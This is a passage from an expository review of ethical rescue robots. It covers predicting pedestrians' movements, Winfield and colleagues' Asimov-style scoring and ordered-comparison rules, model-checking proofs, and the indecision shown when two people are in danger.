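Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, applied the same principle to people who were still walking to their destination. Their robot locates people and objects with its own camera and laser scanner, and treats every object in a person's field of view as a possible destination. For each one, it plans the route the person would take if she knew only about the objects she can see, then simulates her walking that route through the full scene. If she collides with an object she couldn't see, the robot classes the route as dangerous. The robot cannot tell how far down she is looking,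 so it repeats the process for several gaze angles.

The robot then simulates her walk again with itself standing in various positions, and chooses one where she would notice it and plan a safe way round. It works out which particular object she might miss, instead of assuming that she is unaware of danger in general.

Zapata and colleagues first ran 180 simulations of a person crossing a room with a ball on the floor. They discarded 13 because the robot had detected no intention. In the other 167 it judged the danger correctly about 80% of the time, and every error was a false alarm. Roughly two in five of its alarms were false. It missed no dangers in these runs, but that result looks less secure if the 13 discarded runs are counted, because the robot cannot protect a person whose intention it fails to detect. Six volunteers then steered the simulated person with a joystick, with the ball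 hidden from their view, and all six avoided it after the robot appeared.

Finally, five people who had not been told what the robot would do crossed a real room towards a chair while reading, with a backpack in their way. In all five trials the robot moved close to the backpack, and the participants, surprised to varying degrees, carried on to the chair. This is better evidence than a proxy human can give, because real people had to react to the robot, but it is still slight. The participants presumably knew the backpack was there, because the experimenters had told them to ignore it, and the robot came to help them anyway. Zapata and colleagues also report no trials without the robot, which would have shown how many people stumbled unaided.

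### When both sides predict

A person walking towards a robot also predicts what the robot will do. To see what happens when both sides predict, Winfield and his colleagues sent two robots with the same consequence engine towards each other. Each robot used the ballistic model for the other, so each predicted that the other would go straight on. In four of the five runs, they passed without trouble, normally because one turned first. In the other run, both turned at the same time into each other's path, and they blocked each other repeatedly before getting past, like two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side.

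Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports that between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 further trials, all in simulation, ended up in an impasse. In one of them, the robots got free only when each made its fifth turn. Winfield wrote there that the group was still trying to find out what ended the impasse. Random differences in the robots' initial directions almost certainly explain why only some trials had this problem.

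Having each robot model the other as itself might not help, because if each predicted that the other would step aside, both might go straight ahead. People avoid this problem with conventions, such as keeping to one side. A rescue robot risks more than a few seconds' delay, because a person who sees it coming at her may step out of its way and towards the hole.

### Learning how people move

A robot can also learn its model of people from data. An early example was *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), in which Rabinowitz and colleagues had one simulated agent learn to predict the behaviour of others by observing them. Winfield counts this as theory theory because the observer learns rules. More recent predictors run on physical robots among pedestrians.

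*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic et al., 2025) compares a small neural network with the constant-velocity model on a delivery robot. The network was trained on recordings of pedestrians and made a prediction in under 10 milliseconds. In each of ten scenes, one to three people walked set routes across or along the robot's path, and the robot ran once with each predictor. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions, how close the robot came to anyone, and how long it took to reach its goal.

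| People | Predictor | Average error (m) | Closest distance (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 0.46 | 0.50 | 14.8 |
| 1 | Constant velocity | 1.66 | 0.31 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Learned | 0.56 | 0.30 | 24.8 |
| 2 | Constant velocity | 0.75 | 0.22 | 19.8 |
| 3 | Learned | 0.56 | 0.26 | 21.2 |
| 3 | Constant velocity | 0.94 | 0.19 | 18.7 |

The network predicted better in every case. With it, the robot kept further away from people, but took longer to arrive when there were two or three of them. Each row is based on only three or four runs, which may be why the constant-velocity model did worst with a single pedestrian, when that ought to be the easy case. Still, the result points the opposite way from what Schöller and colleagues reported in 2019, and it comes from a moving robot instead of fixed recordings.

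Unlike a delivery robot, which predicts people's movements to stay out of their way, a rescue robot has to get in their way, and recordings of people walking undisturbed contain little about how they respond to that. In *SICNav-Diffusion*, Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem. Their network predicts the paths of everyone in the scene together. The planner then adjusts those paths to fit each plan the robot considers, assuming that people will avoid colliding with it. They tested the approach in 240 laboratory runs, including comparisons with other predictors, and over more than 8 km outdoors. The approach still models people as cooperating to avoid the robot, which a person determined to get past a rescue robot might not do.

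### Learning what people want and know

Other recent robots infer goals from a person's actions and conversation as well as her path. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot controlled by a language model works with a partner whose goal it has not been given. It assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates the probabilities as the partner acts and talks. In a pilot with five people, the task took an average of 5.2 steps with this goal inference and 6.4 without it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) averaged 10.2 steps, and four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration.

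Beliefs matter more in the case of the hole, because the robot's only reason to step in is that the person does not know the hole is there. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate what a person knows from what she could have seen. Their robot follows her round a house and keeps two maps, one of where things are and one of where she thinks they are. It updates her map only with objects that were in front of her and not behind a wall. When she is out of sight, it works out a likely route and assumes that she saw whatever lay along it. The robot uses trained networks to recognise objects and people, but it uses a hand-written rule to infer what she believes from what she could have seen.

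The team tested this in a simulated house where someone had moved most of the objects while the person was out. On average, the robot's estimate of where she believed an object to be was off by about 0.36 metres. Giving the robot perfect object recognition and tracking did not reduce the error, so it came from elsewhere, including the simulator itself. The robot then used the difference between the two maps to tell her about objects that she needed for a task and whose location she had wrong. With the most selective method, 77% of the objects it chose were relevant, but it found only 41% of those it should have mentioned.

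*MindHelper* (2026) adds a condition for acting on such an estimate. Its robot acts only if it infers that a false belief or an unstated goal is keeping the person from finishing a task. It then does the least that will help, such as fetching an apple from the refrigerator for someone who is looking in the wrong place.

Kolb and colleagues suggest that a robot could use their method to alert a factory worker to hazards the worker is unaware of. A robot could likewise warn only the pedestrians who have not seen a hole. But the simulated person in the researchers' tests noticed everything in her field of view. A robot that assumes this would record that a pedestrian with a phone had seen a hole even if she was walking straight towards it without noticing.

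## Turning ethical rules into a choice of action

The consequence engine predicts where each action would leave the person and the robot, and the robot must then choose the best outcome. Asimov's laws rank a person's safety above her orders, and her orders above the robot's own safety. Winfield and his colleagues have built this ranking into humanoid robots in two ways. Vanderelst and Winfield gave every predicted outcome a single score. Bremner and colleagues later replaced the score with a series of comparisons in a fixed order, which people can read and a computer can check.

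### A single score

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot starts from distance. For each action, it predicts how far from the hazard the person will end up, and converts that distance into a safety value between 0 and 1:

*safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))*

Here d is the final distance in metres. The safety value is about 0.08 for a person standing at the hazard, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.75 at 36 cm. Beyond about 75 cm it is over 0.99, so extra distance makes almost no difference. The robot uses the same function for its own safety. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily, and say that other values gave similar results.

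The robot then works out how desirable the action is, in one of two ways:

- If the person's safety is above 0.75, *score = robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience*.
- If the person's safety is 0.75 or less, *score = person's safety*.

Obedience is 1 if the action carries out an order from the person, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if she has given none. In effect, 36 cm is the threshold between safety and danger for the person. The robot weighs her orders against its own safety while she is safe, but considers only her safety when she is in danger.

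The robot's behavior suggests that 0.75 is a multiplier. If it were subtracted from the obedience term instead, every rescue against orders would score −0.75 or lower, while letting the person reach the hazard would score 0.08. The robot would then never disobey her to save her, but it did so in the last of the four experiments.

The ethical layer repeated this calculation about once a second. It could replace the robot's destination with the best-scoring one, but only if that option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Without this margin, noise might have made the robot keep switching between two options with almost equal scores.

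### Four experiments with humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the score with the two NAO robots and two tables described earlier, and designated one table as dangerous. The proxy human could order the robot to go to either table, and the robot used speech recognition to understand the order. All four experiments used the same program and differed only in the robots' destinations, the order and the position of the hazard.

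The scores in this table follow from the formula if each robot ends up either at the hazard or well away from it.

| Experiment | Rejected option | Score | Chosen option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation: the robot's own goal is the hazard | Go to the hazard | 0.08 | Go to the safe table | 1.00 |
| Obedience: the proxy orders the robot to the hazard | Go to the safe table | 0.25 | Go to the hazard | 0.83 |
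| Rescue: the proxy is walking to the hazard | Carry on to the safe table | 0.08 | Intercept the proxy | Up to 1.00 |
| Rescue against an order: the same, but the proxy has ordered the robot to the safe table | Obey | 0.08 | Intercept the proxy | Up to 0.25 |

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five trials of each experiment, and the robot behaved as Asimov's laws require. In the obedience experiment, it walked to the table it had avoided when it had no orders. In the rescue experiment, it had to approach the hazard to get in the proxy's way, and ended up closer to the hazard than the proxy did. In the final experiment, it stopped the proxy, then went to the table it had been told to visit.

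In a variation in the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield had the proxy order the robot to a dangerous table and then walk to a safe one. The robot left the proxy alone and obeyed, which helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that any walking proxy would have made the robot disobey.

However, neither robot could have come within the 36 cm that the formula counts as dangerous, because a separate routine stopped both robots half a metre from any table they were heading for. The robot acted on a prediction that left this routine out.

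### Two problems with the arithmetic

The last row of the table does not fit the published rule for changing destination. Rescuing the proxy against its order scores at most 0.25 and obeying scores 0.08, a difference of at most 0.17, which is below the required margin of 0.2. The ethical layer should therefore have let the robot obey while the proxy walked to the hazard. The ordinary rescue has a similar problem, because two interception points that both keep everyone safe have nearly the same score, so neither would beat the next best option by 0.2.

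The 2016 preprint gives a different margin, which may explain the discrepancy. There, the best option had to beat the *worst* one by more than 0.2. In the ordinary rescue, the gap between intercepting the proxy and letting it reach the hazard would be about 0.9. In the rescue against an order, the robot could also consider walking to the hazard itself. If it got there first, it would block the proxy, but it would be in danger and would have disobeyed, for a score of 0.08 − 0.75 = −0.67, which is 0.92 below the best option. The most likely explanation is that the robot still used the older margin and the later paper misdescribes it, but the paper does not settle the matter.

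The other problem is more serious because it concerns the ranking itself. Vanderelst and Winfield say the robot considers its own safety only if this does not lead to harm or disobedience. But the two formulas give scores on the same scale, and the robot compares those scores directly. Suppose that obeying an order would leave the person 30 cm from the hazard. She counts as in danger, and the action scores 0.62. Intercepting her would keep her well away from the hazard, but it scores no more than 0.25 because it breaks the order, so the robot would obey and leave her in danger.

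The robot can also put its own safety before the person's. If it can rescue someone only by standing at the hazard, the rescue scores 0.08, while leaving her 20 cm from the hazard scores 0.38. The experiments could not have revealed this, because the proxy always headed either straight for the hazard or somewhere safe.

An engineer could fix the formula by subtracting a large constant from every outcome in which the person is in danger. Noticing that it needs fixing is harder, because the formula appears to put the person first. A single score is also easy to turn against people, since changing its sign would make the robot pick the worst outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) raise this kind of risk in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*.

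### Comparing outcomes in order

Bremner and colleagues gave up the single score because it was hard for people to understand and hard to verify. Their robot keeps its measurements separate and compares any two tasks by asking these questions in turn:

1. Which task keeps the person further from danger?
2. Which task brings the robot closer to where she ordered it to go?
3. Which task keeps the robot further from danger?
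4. If the person is close to danger, which task involves less walking? If she is not, which one gives the robot longer to wait at the interception point?

The robot moves on to the next question only if the two tasks tie on the current one. The last question is an addition to Asimov's laws. Arriving early leaves room for errors in the predicted walking times, and a short walk makes a humanoid robot less likely to fall.

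Two predicted distances are almost never exactly equal, so the robot would hardly ever get past the first question without some rule about what counts as a tie. Bremner and colleagues set a threshold for each measurement. For danger, it was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. If both tasks leave the person more than 1.5 metres from the hazard, they tie. If only one does, that task wins. If neither does, the task that leaves her further away wins. (The paper's formal definition prints the inequalities the other way round, but its explanation and its experiments fit the version given here.)

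This removes the fault in the single score. If obeying the person would leave her 30 cm from the hazard and intercepting her would leave her a metre away, the robot intercepts her. It makes this choice without considering her order, and no amount of danger to itself can change it.

Because the ranking is strict, one extra centimetre of distance for a person inside the threshold outweighs obeying any order or saving the robot from destruction. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* used a similar ranking and acknowledges that it could not allow for exceptions, though it may be acceptable for a robot to move too close to someone if this saves the robot from being destroyed. A weighted sum can express that trade-off, but it may also allow trade-offs that nobody intended.

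Choosing the thresholds is also an ethical decision. Bremner and colleagues point out that a higher threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself. The ordered list lets anyone who reads the program find this threshold and see what it does.

### A planner for rescues

A robot can only choose a rescue if a rescue is among its options. The 2014 robot tested about 30 points on a grid every time, whether or not anyone needed help. Bremner and colleagues doubted that this would work in most places, because there would be too many possible actions to simulate. They also did not want to rewrite the robot's ordinary controller to suggest rescues, because engineers could then no longer test the ethical layer separately.

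Their solution was to put a planner inside the ethical layer. The robot first simulates the controller's normal tasks, which in the experiments were walking to one table or the other. The planner adds three more tasks only if all of the normal ones leave the person too close to danger. One is walking to the earliest point on her predicted path that the robot can reach before her. The other two are walking to points evenly spaced further along the path. The robot then simulates these three tasks and compares all five.

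Bremner and colleagues concede that the planner does not generalise well. They wrote it for a person walking towards a hazard, and the only help it can plan is for the robot to stand in the person's way. It would never have the robot shut a door or call out a warning. For future work, they suggest a method that searches the possible actions more widely, but such a search would need a single overall score to guide it, which would bring back some of the difficulty that the ordered list was meant to remove.

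They repeated the four earlier experiments with NAO robots and added a fifth, describing one representative trial of each. They counted anything within a metre of the dangerous table as in danger, so the 1.5-metre threshold left room for error. In the rescue, going to either table or to the furthest interception point would have let the proxy get too close. The other two interception points would have kept the proxy safe but put the robot within its own danger threshold. The robot chose the one further from the hazard.

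The simulated walking times were slightly off, so the robot reached the proxy from the side instead of standing in its path. It still stopped the proxy because it updated its plan about once a second. In the fifth experiment, the rule about waiting time made the robot choose a later interception point, and it blocked the proxy's path directly, although much closer to the hazard. The arena was so small that Bremner and colleagues had to shrink the danger zone to half a metre, and the thresholds to one metre, for the rule to have any effect.

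In the test that set a rescue against an order, the proxy ordered the robot to go to the dangerous table and was walking there itself. The robot stopped the proxy from getting there, then continued to the table as ordered. Asimov's laws require this because they rank obeying an order above the robot's safety, however pointless the order is.

### The ethical black box

These accounts of the robot's decisions come from its own log. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Bremner and colleagues built one into the ethical layer. It records, with timestamps, the positions of the robots and objects, the tasks under consideration, the measurements for each task, and each step of the reasoning.

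The robot's reasoning is readable because its program uses the belief-desire-intention style. Such a program stores facts as "beliefs", which are table entries such as "the person is close to danger", and has explicit rules for what to do when certain beliefs hold. For each decision, the log lists the beliefs at that moment, the rule that applied and the results of the comparisons. An investigator can see, for instance, that the robot disobeyed an order because the ordered task would have left the person within 1.5 metres of the hazard.

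A robot that gives each option a single score can also keep a log, as Vanderelst and Winfield's did. But an investigator who reads that one option scored 0.25 and another 0.08 cannot tell whether the difference came from the person's safety or the robot's own. Bremner and colleagues also argue that outsiders should be able to read the records, and note that carmakers with similar recorders have so far let only their own experts see the data.

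A readable log brings the robot closer to being able to justify its actions, which the 2014 robot could not do at all. However, the robot can justify an action only by referring to its rules. The log can show that the robot put the person's safety before her order, but not why safety should come first.

### Checking every case

Five experiments cover only five situations, whereas model checking can cover every situation that a simplified model contains. A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program. When a run could continue in more than one way, for example because a sensor reading could be true or false, the checker follows one possibility to the end, then goes back and follows the other. It checks each run against a property written in logic, such as "the robot never picks a task when another would be safer for the person". If a run violates the property,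 the checker reports that run as a counterexample. If the property holds in every run, the checker has proved it for that model.

This requires a limited number of possibilities. A distance in metres can take infinitely many values, which is one reason Bremner and colleagues wanted comparisons instead of a formula.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield made the first attempt with the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rewrote the e-puck experiment in Java, on a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step, and the robot could move to any square. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if the robot believed someone was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in.

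They then used another model checker, which calculates probabilities, and found that one of the two people never fell into the hole, while the other fell in about 72% of the time. Before the robot could tell that anyone was in danger, it always went to the same far corner, because this was the closest it could safely get to its goal. From there, the hole lay between it and the second person. So an ordinary navigation habit determined who fell, not the ethical rules. The exact figure means little for real robots because the grid was so crude, but the example shows how much people's safety can depend on parts of the program that nobody thinks of as ethical.

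They also tested the engine by itself, to get a result that did not depend on the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. This gave 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action that would put a person in the hole only when all the other actions would too.

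### What the 2019 proof covers

A weakness of the 2015 work was that Dennis and her colleagues had verified a rewritten version of the engine rather than the program that had controlled the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues narrowed this gap by writing the ethical rules in Python, the language used to control their robot, and building a tool to translate them automatically into a form the model checker could use. The checker still worked on a model of the Python code, and they recommend developing one that checks the code directly. They archived the files needed for the verification.

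They proved three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. Suppose the robot has picked task 1 when it could have picked task 2:

- Task 2 was not better for the person's safety.
- If task 2 would have brought the robot closer to where the person ordered it to go, then task 2 was worse for her safety.
- If task 2 would have been safer for the robot, then it was worse for the person's safety or left the robot further from where she had ordered it to go.

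With two tasks to compare, each proof took less than a minute. Each of the three main comparisons can favour task 1, favour task 2 or be a tie, which gives 27 combinations before the tie-breaking rules. With three tasks there are three pairs to compare, which raises the number of combinations to 19,683. Bremner and colleagues stopped the three-task check after it ran for a week without finishing.

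Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the robot would always end up choosing one of the three tasks, but the checker quickly found cases in which it chose none. The checker was trying every combination of results, including impossible ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. No task is best in such a circle, so the program does nothing. Real distances cannot produce this result, so the researchers excluded these cases from the check. All the proofs then succeeded, in about three days each. Bremner and colleagues suggest that a monitor on the robot could watch for violations of such assumptions and warn when the proof no longer applies.

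The proof does not quite cover the experiments. Bremner and colleagues say that checking three tasks is sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue trials the robot compared five tasks, three from the planner and the two tables. The rules compare tasks in pairs, so it would be surprising if they failed with five, but the checker did not verify that case.

The proof also does not show that the comparisons are correct. The checker tests what the robot would do if task 1 is safer for the person, if task 2 is safer, and if they tie, but it does not check how the program decides which of these is true. If a programmer had copied the inequalities from the paper's formal definition as printed, the robot would have preferred tasks that put people closer to danger, and the proof would still have succeeded.

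Like the proof for the 2015 engine, this one does not cover the robot's predictions. It would hold even if the robot's planner suggested only useless places to stand, because the robot would correctly pick the least bad of them. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they write that it is possible to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

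Verifying a robot's rules is still useful because, if the robot lets someone fall, investigators can largely rule out that it ranked its own safety above the person's. They can then concentrate on the tracking, the simulation, the planner and the code that compares distances.

### Rules for different circumstances

Bremner and colleagues' robot uses the same ranking in every situation, which is unlikely to suit a robot in a home or hospital. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes ETHAN, an earlier system for unmanned aircraft that considered ethics only in exceptional circumstances. A planner labelled each plan with the principles it would break, such as avoiding a collision or obeying the Rules of the Air, and ETHAN ranked the plans by a policy written for that particular situation.

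Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) developed a more general method in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. In one example, a house can turn off its lights to save energy. Having the lights off adds 1 point. Poor visibility subtracts 10 points during the day and in the evening, but nothing at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning the lights off would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the house leaves them on. The house turns them off at night, when visibility doesn't affect the score, and during the day, when people can see by daylight, because doing so scores 1 in both cases.

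Users may set these values themselves, and a setting that makes sense in one situation can be dangerous in another. For example, someone who tells the house never to wake anybody at night may not have considered fires. Dennis and colleagues use model checking to test whether every context respects the most important values, such as keeping the residents safe. They also require contexts that can apply at the same time not to give different values to the same thing.

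Their system can also apply rules that don't add up good and bad outcomes. One is based on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should be used merely as a means to an end. The program requires that anyone the robot affects in order to achieve its goal also benefit from that goal. Under this rule, a robot could push a person away from a hole for her own good, but it could not push a bystander into her path to stop her, even if the bystander would only be bruised. The danger scores of the 2014 robot could not make this distinction, because they recorded what happened to each person, not how it happened.

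Several recent projects use rules with exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine such rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes during rehabilitation. For example, if a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks on its screen how the patient is feeling. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

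A separate program monitors the robot while it runs and intervenes to enforce the rules. In simulation and on a real robot, De Sanctis and colleagues found that this added almost no delay, and staff could add or remove rules without rebuilding the system.

The order of the exceptions matters here as much as the order of the comparisons in Bremner and colleagues' robot. De Sanctis and colleagues made the robot check for physical problems only after encouraging the patient, so that it would not interrupt sessions unnecessarily. So when a patient stops because of pain, the robot first urges them to carry on. They say that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe problems, but that moves an important ethical decision outside the rules meant to contain such decisions.

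Rules like these respond to what is happening now, whereas a consequence engine predicts what would happen next. The two could work together if one of a rule's conditions were a prediction, such as "the patient will fall if she stands up".

Other tools look for mistakes before anyone builds the robot. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) helps people without technical training to write a set of rules and check that it is coherent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a check on the robot's design. In its example, engineers had accidentally designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool found that this broke one of the rules, and it produced the sequence of events that would lead to the violation. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying such checks throughout an AI system's development, instead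 of only to the finished system.

### Deciding what to prove

All these methods can show that a machine follows its rules, but somebody has to decide whether the rules are good. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposed ethical version of the Turing test. Researchers give the same dilemmas to a machine and an ethicist, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. This would identify a robot with badly chosen rules, such as one that walks into danger to obey a pointless order. The test works only for dilemmas where the ethicist's answer is good enough to be the standard.

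Dennis and Fisher had worked on verified machine ethics for about a decade when they wrote in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) that they had never systematically worked out which properties an ethical machine should have. They do not think asking the people affected about their values is enough to guarantee that a system is correct. Some dilemmas have no agreed solution, so a model checker has no agreed property to prove for them.

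## Choosing when two people are in danger

Winfield and colleagues gave their e-puck robot, A, a dilemma of this kind in 2014. The first two trials had gone well, but the team felt the paper needed to do more than report that the robot worked, so they added a second proxy human, H2, for trial 3. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and pointed straight at it, while A kept its old starting point and goal. A had no rule for choosing between the proxies.

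In 33 runs, A saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. A had saved the lone proxy in every run of trial 2, but here it saved 22 of the 66 proxies. A robot that picked one proxy at random in each run and always reached it would have saved 33.

In one of the failed runs, the engine had predicted danger for both proxies by 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds A had still not settled on one, and by 10.5 seconds it could no longer save either, so it turned round and drove on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues say there was clearly time to save one proxy in the failed runs. Their videos show A losing that time by setting off towards one proxy, then turning towards the other when the engine predicted danger for it. Winfield wrote that the robot "changes its mind", then conceded to a reader that this was too anthropomorphic, although the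 robot does change its decision.

The successes surprised the team, who attributed them to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one proxy before the other. A then had a head start towards that proxy. Once A had turned it away, the run resembled trial 2, and three times A had enough time left to reach the other proxy as well. But noise can also do harm during a run, because a small error in a measured position or heading can make A turn back towards the other proxy.

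In 2025, Winfield still described trial 3 as, to his knowledge, the first experimental demonstration of an ethical robot facing a balanced dilemma.

### The same dilemma with humanoid robots

Winfield later reported five runs with NAO robots. The rescuer started midway between two danger zones and slightly in front of them, and a proxy human walked towards each zone. In three runs, the rescuer set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and says this is partly because it can choose a new action about once a second. He describes the paths but does not say how many proxies were rescued.

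Whether the ethical layer's 0.2 margin should have stopped the robot from switching between rescues depends on which description of the margin is right. Vanderelst and Winfield's published rule compares the best option with the next best. Two equally good rescues differ by about zero, so the layer would have imposed neither, and the robot would have kept its existing destination. The rule in their 2016 preprint compares the best option with the worst. Either rescue beats letting both proxies reach the hazard by far more than 0.2, so the layer would impose whichever rescue was slightly ahead, and might impose the other a second later.

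The three switches fit the preprint's rule much better than the published one. They don't quite rule out the published rule, because a small change in a proxy's predicted stopping point can change its score sharply. About 25 cm from the hazard, where the safety formula is most sensitive, a shift of 8 cm changes the score by about 0.2. But Winfield says the robot ran the same code as in the rescues with one proxy, and those rescues also fit the preprint's rule better. The robot probably did apply the margin, but in a form that could not stop it switching between two good rescues.

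The preprint also reports an unintended preference. Vanderelst and Winfield made both tables dangerous and sent a proxy to each, one walking as fast as the rescuer and the other more slowly. They thought a reasonable robot would first save the person closest to danger, then try to save the other. Their robot went to the slower proxy each time. In ten more runs, they gave the proxies equal speeds, and the robot went to whichever happened to be slower.

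This happened because the layer added the two proxies' safety values together. Suppose the robot could stop the fast walker 30 cm from her table or the slow walker a metre from his. Whoever it leaves will reach the hazard and score 0.08. Stopping the fast walker gives 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70, while stopping the slow one gives 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08. The robot evaluates one move at a time, so it never tests stopping the fast walker and then going back for the slow one.

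Adding the values also undermines the rule that people come before the robot. A total of 1.08 is above the program's 0.75 threshold for safety even though one of the two people has reached the hazard. If the program applied the rule literally, it would then start counting the robot's own safety too.

This preference may also explain some of the switching. If two people were walking at nearly the same speed, small changes in their measured speeds from one second to the next could change the robot's choice. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that one could call the behaviour unethical, and they suggest using formal verification to catch such surprises. A model checker could have caught this one, but only if someone had specified that the robot should go first to the person closest to danger.

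### What it costs to turn round

The e-puck started its decision afresh every half second. This helped when one person was in danger but became a weakness with two, because the robot kept no record that it had already set off towards one of them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, describe it as "in effect, memoryless".

An invented example shows the cost. A robot stands midway between two points where it could intercept someone, each a metre away. It moves at 0.1 metres a second and has 12 seconds before both people are lost. Ignoring the time it takes to turn,

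*arrival time = 10 + 2 × (seconds spent driving the wrong way)*

Each second in the wrong direction counts twice, because the robot has to undo it.

| What the robot does | Arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its first choice | 10 s | Saves one person |
| Switches once, after 0.5 s | 11 s | Saves one person |
| Switches once, after 1 s | 12 s | Saves one person, just in time |
| Switches once, after 2 s | 14 s | Saves nobody |
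| Chooses at random every 0.5 s | Almost never in time | About 1 chance in 26,000 of saving anyone |

A robot with accurate predictions would not make the fatal switch, though. After 2 seconds it is 0.8 metres from one point and 1.2 metres from the other, with 10 seconds left. Its engine would predict that it could reach the nearer point in 8 seconds and the other in 12, so it would keep heading for the nearer one. Such a robot might use up its spare time turning back and forth near the middle, but once it could reach only one person, it would have to go to her.

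So frequent decisions cannot fully explain the 14 failures. The scoring may have treated a hopeless rescue as still possible, because the e-puck's pull towards endangered robots rewarded A for getting closer to a proxy whether or not A would arrive in time. Prediction errors could also have contributed, since a robot that has used up its spare time cannot make up for a slightly wrong speed or heading.

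### Ways to stop the switching

A switching margin helps if the robot compares each new option with the one it is already pursuing. Suppose both rescues are worth 0.90 and noise moves each score by up to 0.05. The gap never exceeds 0.10, so a robot with a margin of 0.20 stays with the rescue it has started. If the tracking gets worse and the noise reaches 0.15, the gap can reach 0.30 and the switching can start again. A wider margin would prevent that, but it would also make the robot ignore some good reasons to change course.

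Commitment is stricter because the robot remembers its first decision and sticks to it. In their 2015 talk, Winfield and colleagues reject this as "just as bad" and call it a move from indecision to "uni-decision". Their objection is reasonable if the chosen person sees the hole and stops, because the robot would keep driving towards someone who no longer needed help.

But "just as bad" is too strong. In the example, the robot can't reach the other person in time if it turns after the first second, so it loses almost nothing by keeping its first choice. If it had 20 seconds instead of 12, it could turn as late as 5 seconds in, and someone might then die because it had committed blindly. A sensible compromise would be for the robot to keep its target until that person is safe or out of reach, or until another rescue becomes much better.

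A random choice also works, provided that the robot makes it only once. The last row of the table shows that sticking to the choice matters as much as making it at random. A reader of Winfield's blog post pointed out that in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equal harms picks one course at random and then sticks to it without hesitation.

A priority rule may or may not stop the switching. "Always save H" would, because nothing the robot measures can change which proxy is H. The more reasonable-sounding "Save whoever is closest to the hole" can bring the switching back. If two people are almost equally close, measurement errors can change which of them ranks closest every half second, and the robot will change its target each time. A rule like this still needs a margin for switching or a commitment to the first choice.

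The robot could sometimes avoid the choice by shouting "danger!" to both people at once. If either stops, the robot only has to intercept the other. Neither version of the dilemma included a warning.

### Buridan's ass

In an old puzzle named after the philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands exactly between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) extends the puzzle to physical systems in general, claiming that a choice between separate options "cannot be made within a bounded length of time" if it depends on something that varies continuously, such as a position.

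Lamport assumes that the donkey's position after any given time varies continuously with its starting position. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. Some starting positions in between must therefore leave it between the bales however long one waits, even long enough for it to starve.

Lamport considers several solutions. One is a rule that the donkey should do something specific, such as going left, whenever it cannot decide. But deciding whether it can decide is the same kind of problem. Adding noise does not remove the difficulty either, because a random vibration can knock a ball off a knife edge but is just as likely to keep up a ball that was about to fall. Deciding in advance does work. A driver who always waits for the train at a level crossing will never be caught on the track, but will also wait when the train is an hour away.

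The robot in trial 3 behaves much like Lamport's undecided driver, who starts to cross and then switches between brake and accelerator, but the cause is different. Lamport explains that digital computers can normally make decisions in a fixed time because they work with stored values, in which every bit is already a 0 or a 1. A robot that samples positions twice a second can store them as numbers and apply a rule such as "go to H unless H2 scores higher", which gives an answer even in an exact tie.

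The principle does apply where continuous signals enter the computer. A circuit that has to turn a voltage into a 0 or a 1 can get stuck in between, and engineers cannot rule this out completely. But the chance of it falls exponentially with the time they allow the circuit to settle, so a short extra wait makes it negligible. It is very unlikely to explain failures in 14 of 33 runs. The e-puck did reach decisions, but it could make a new one every half second, and the new ones differed from the old.

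### Whom to save

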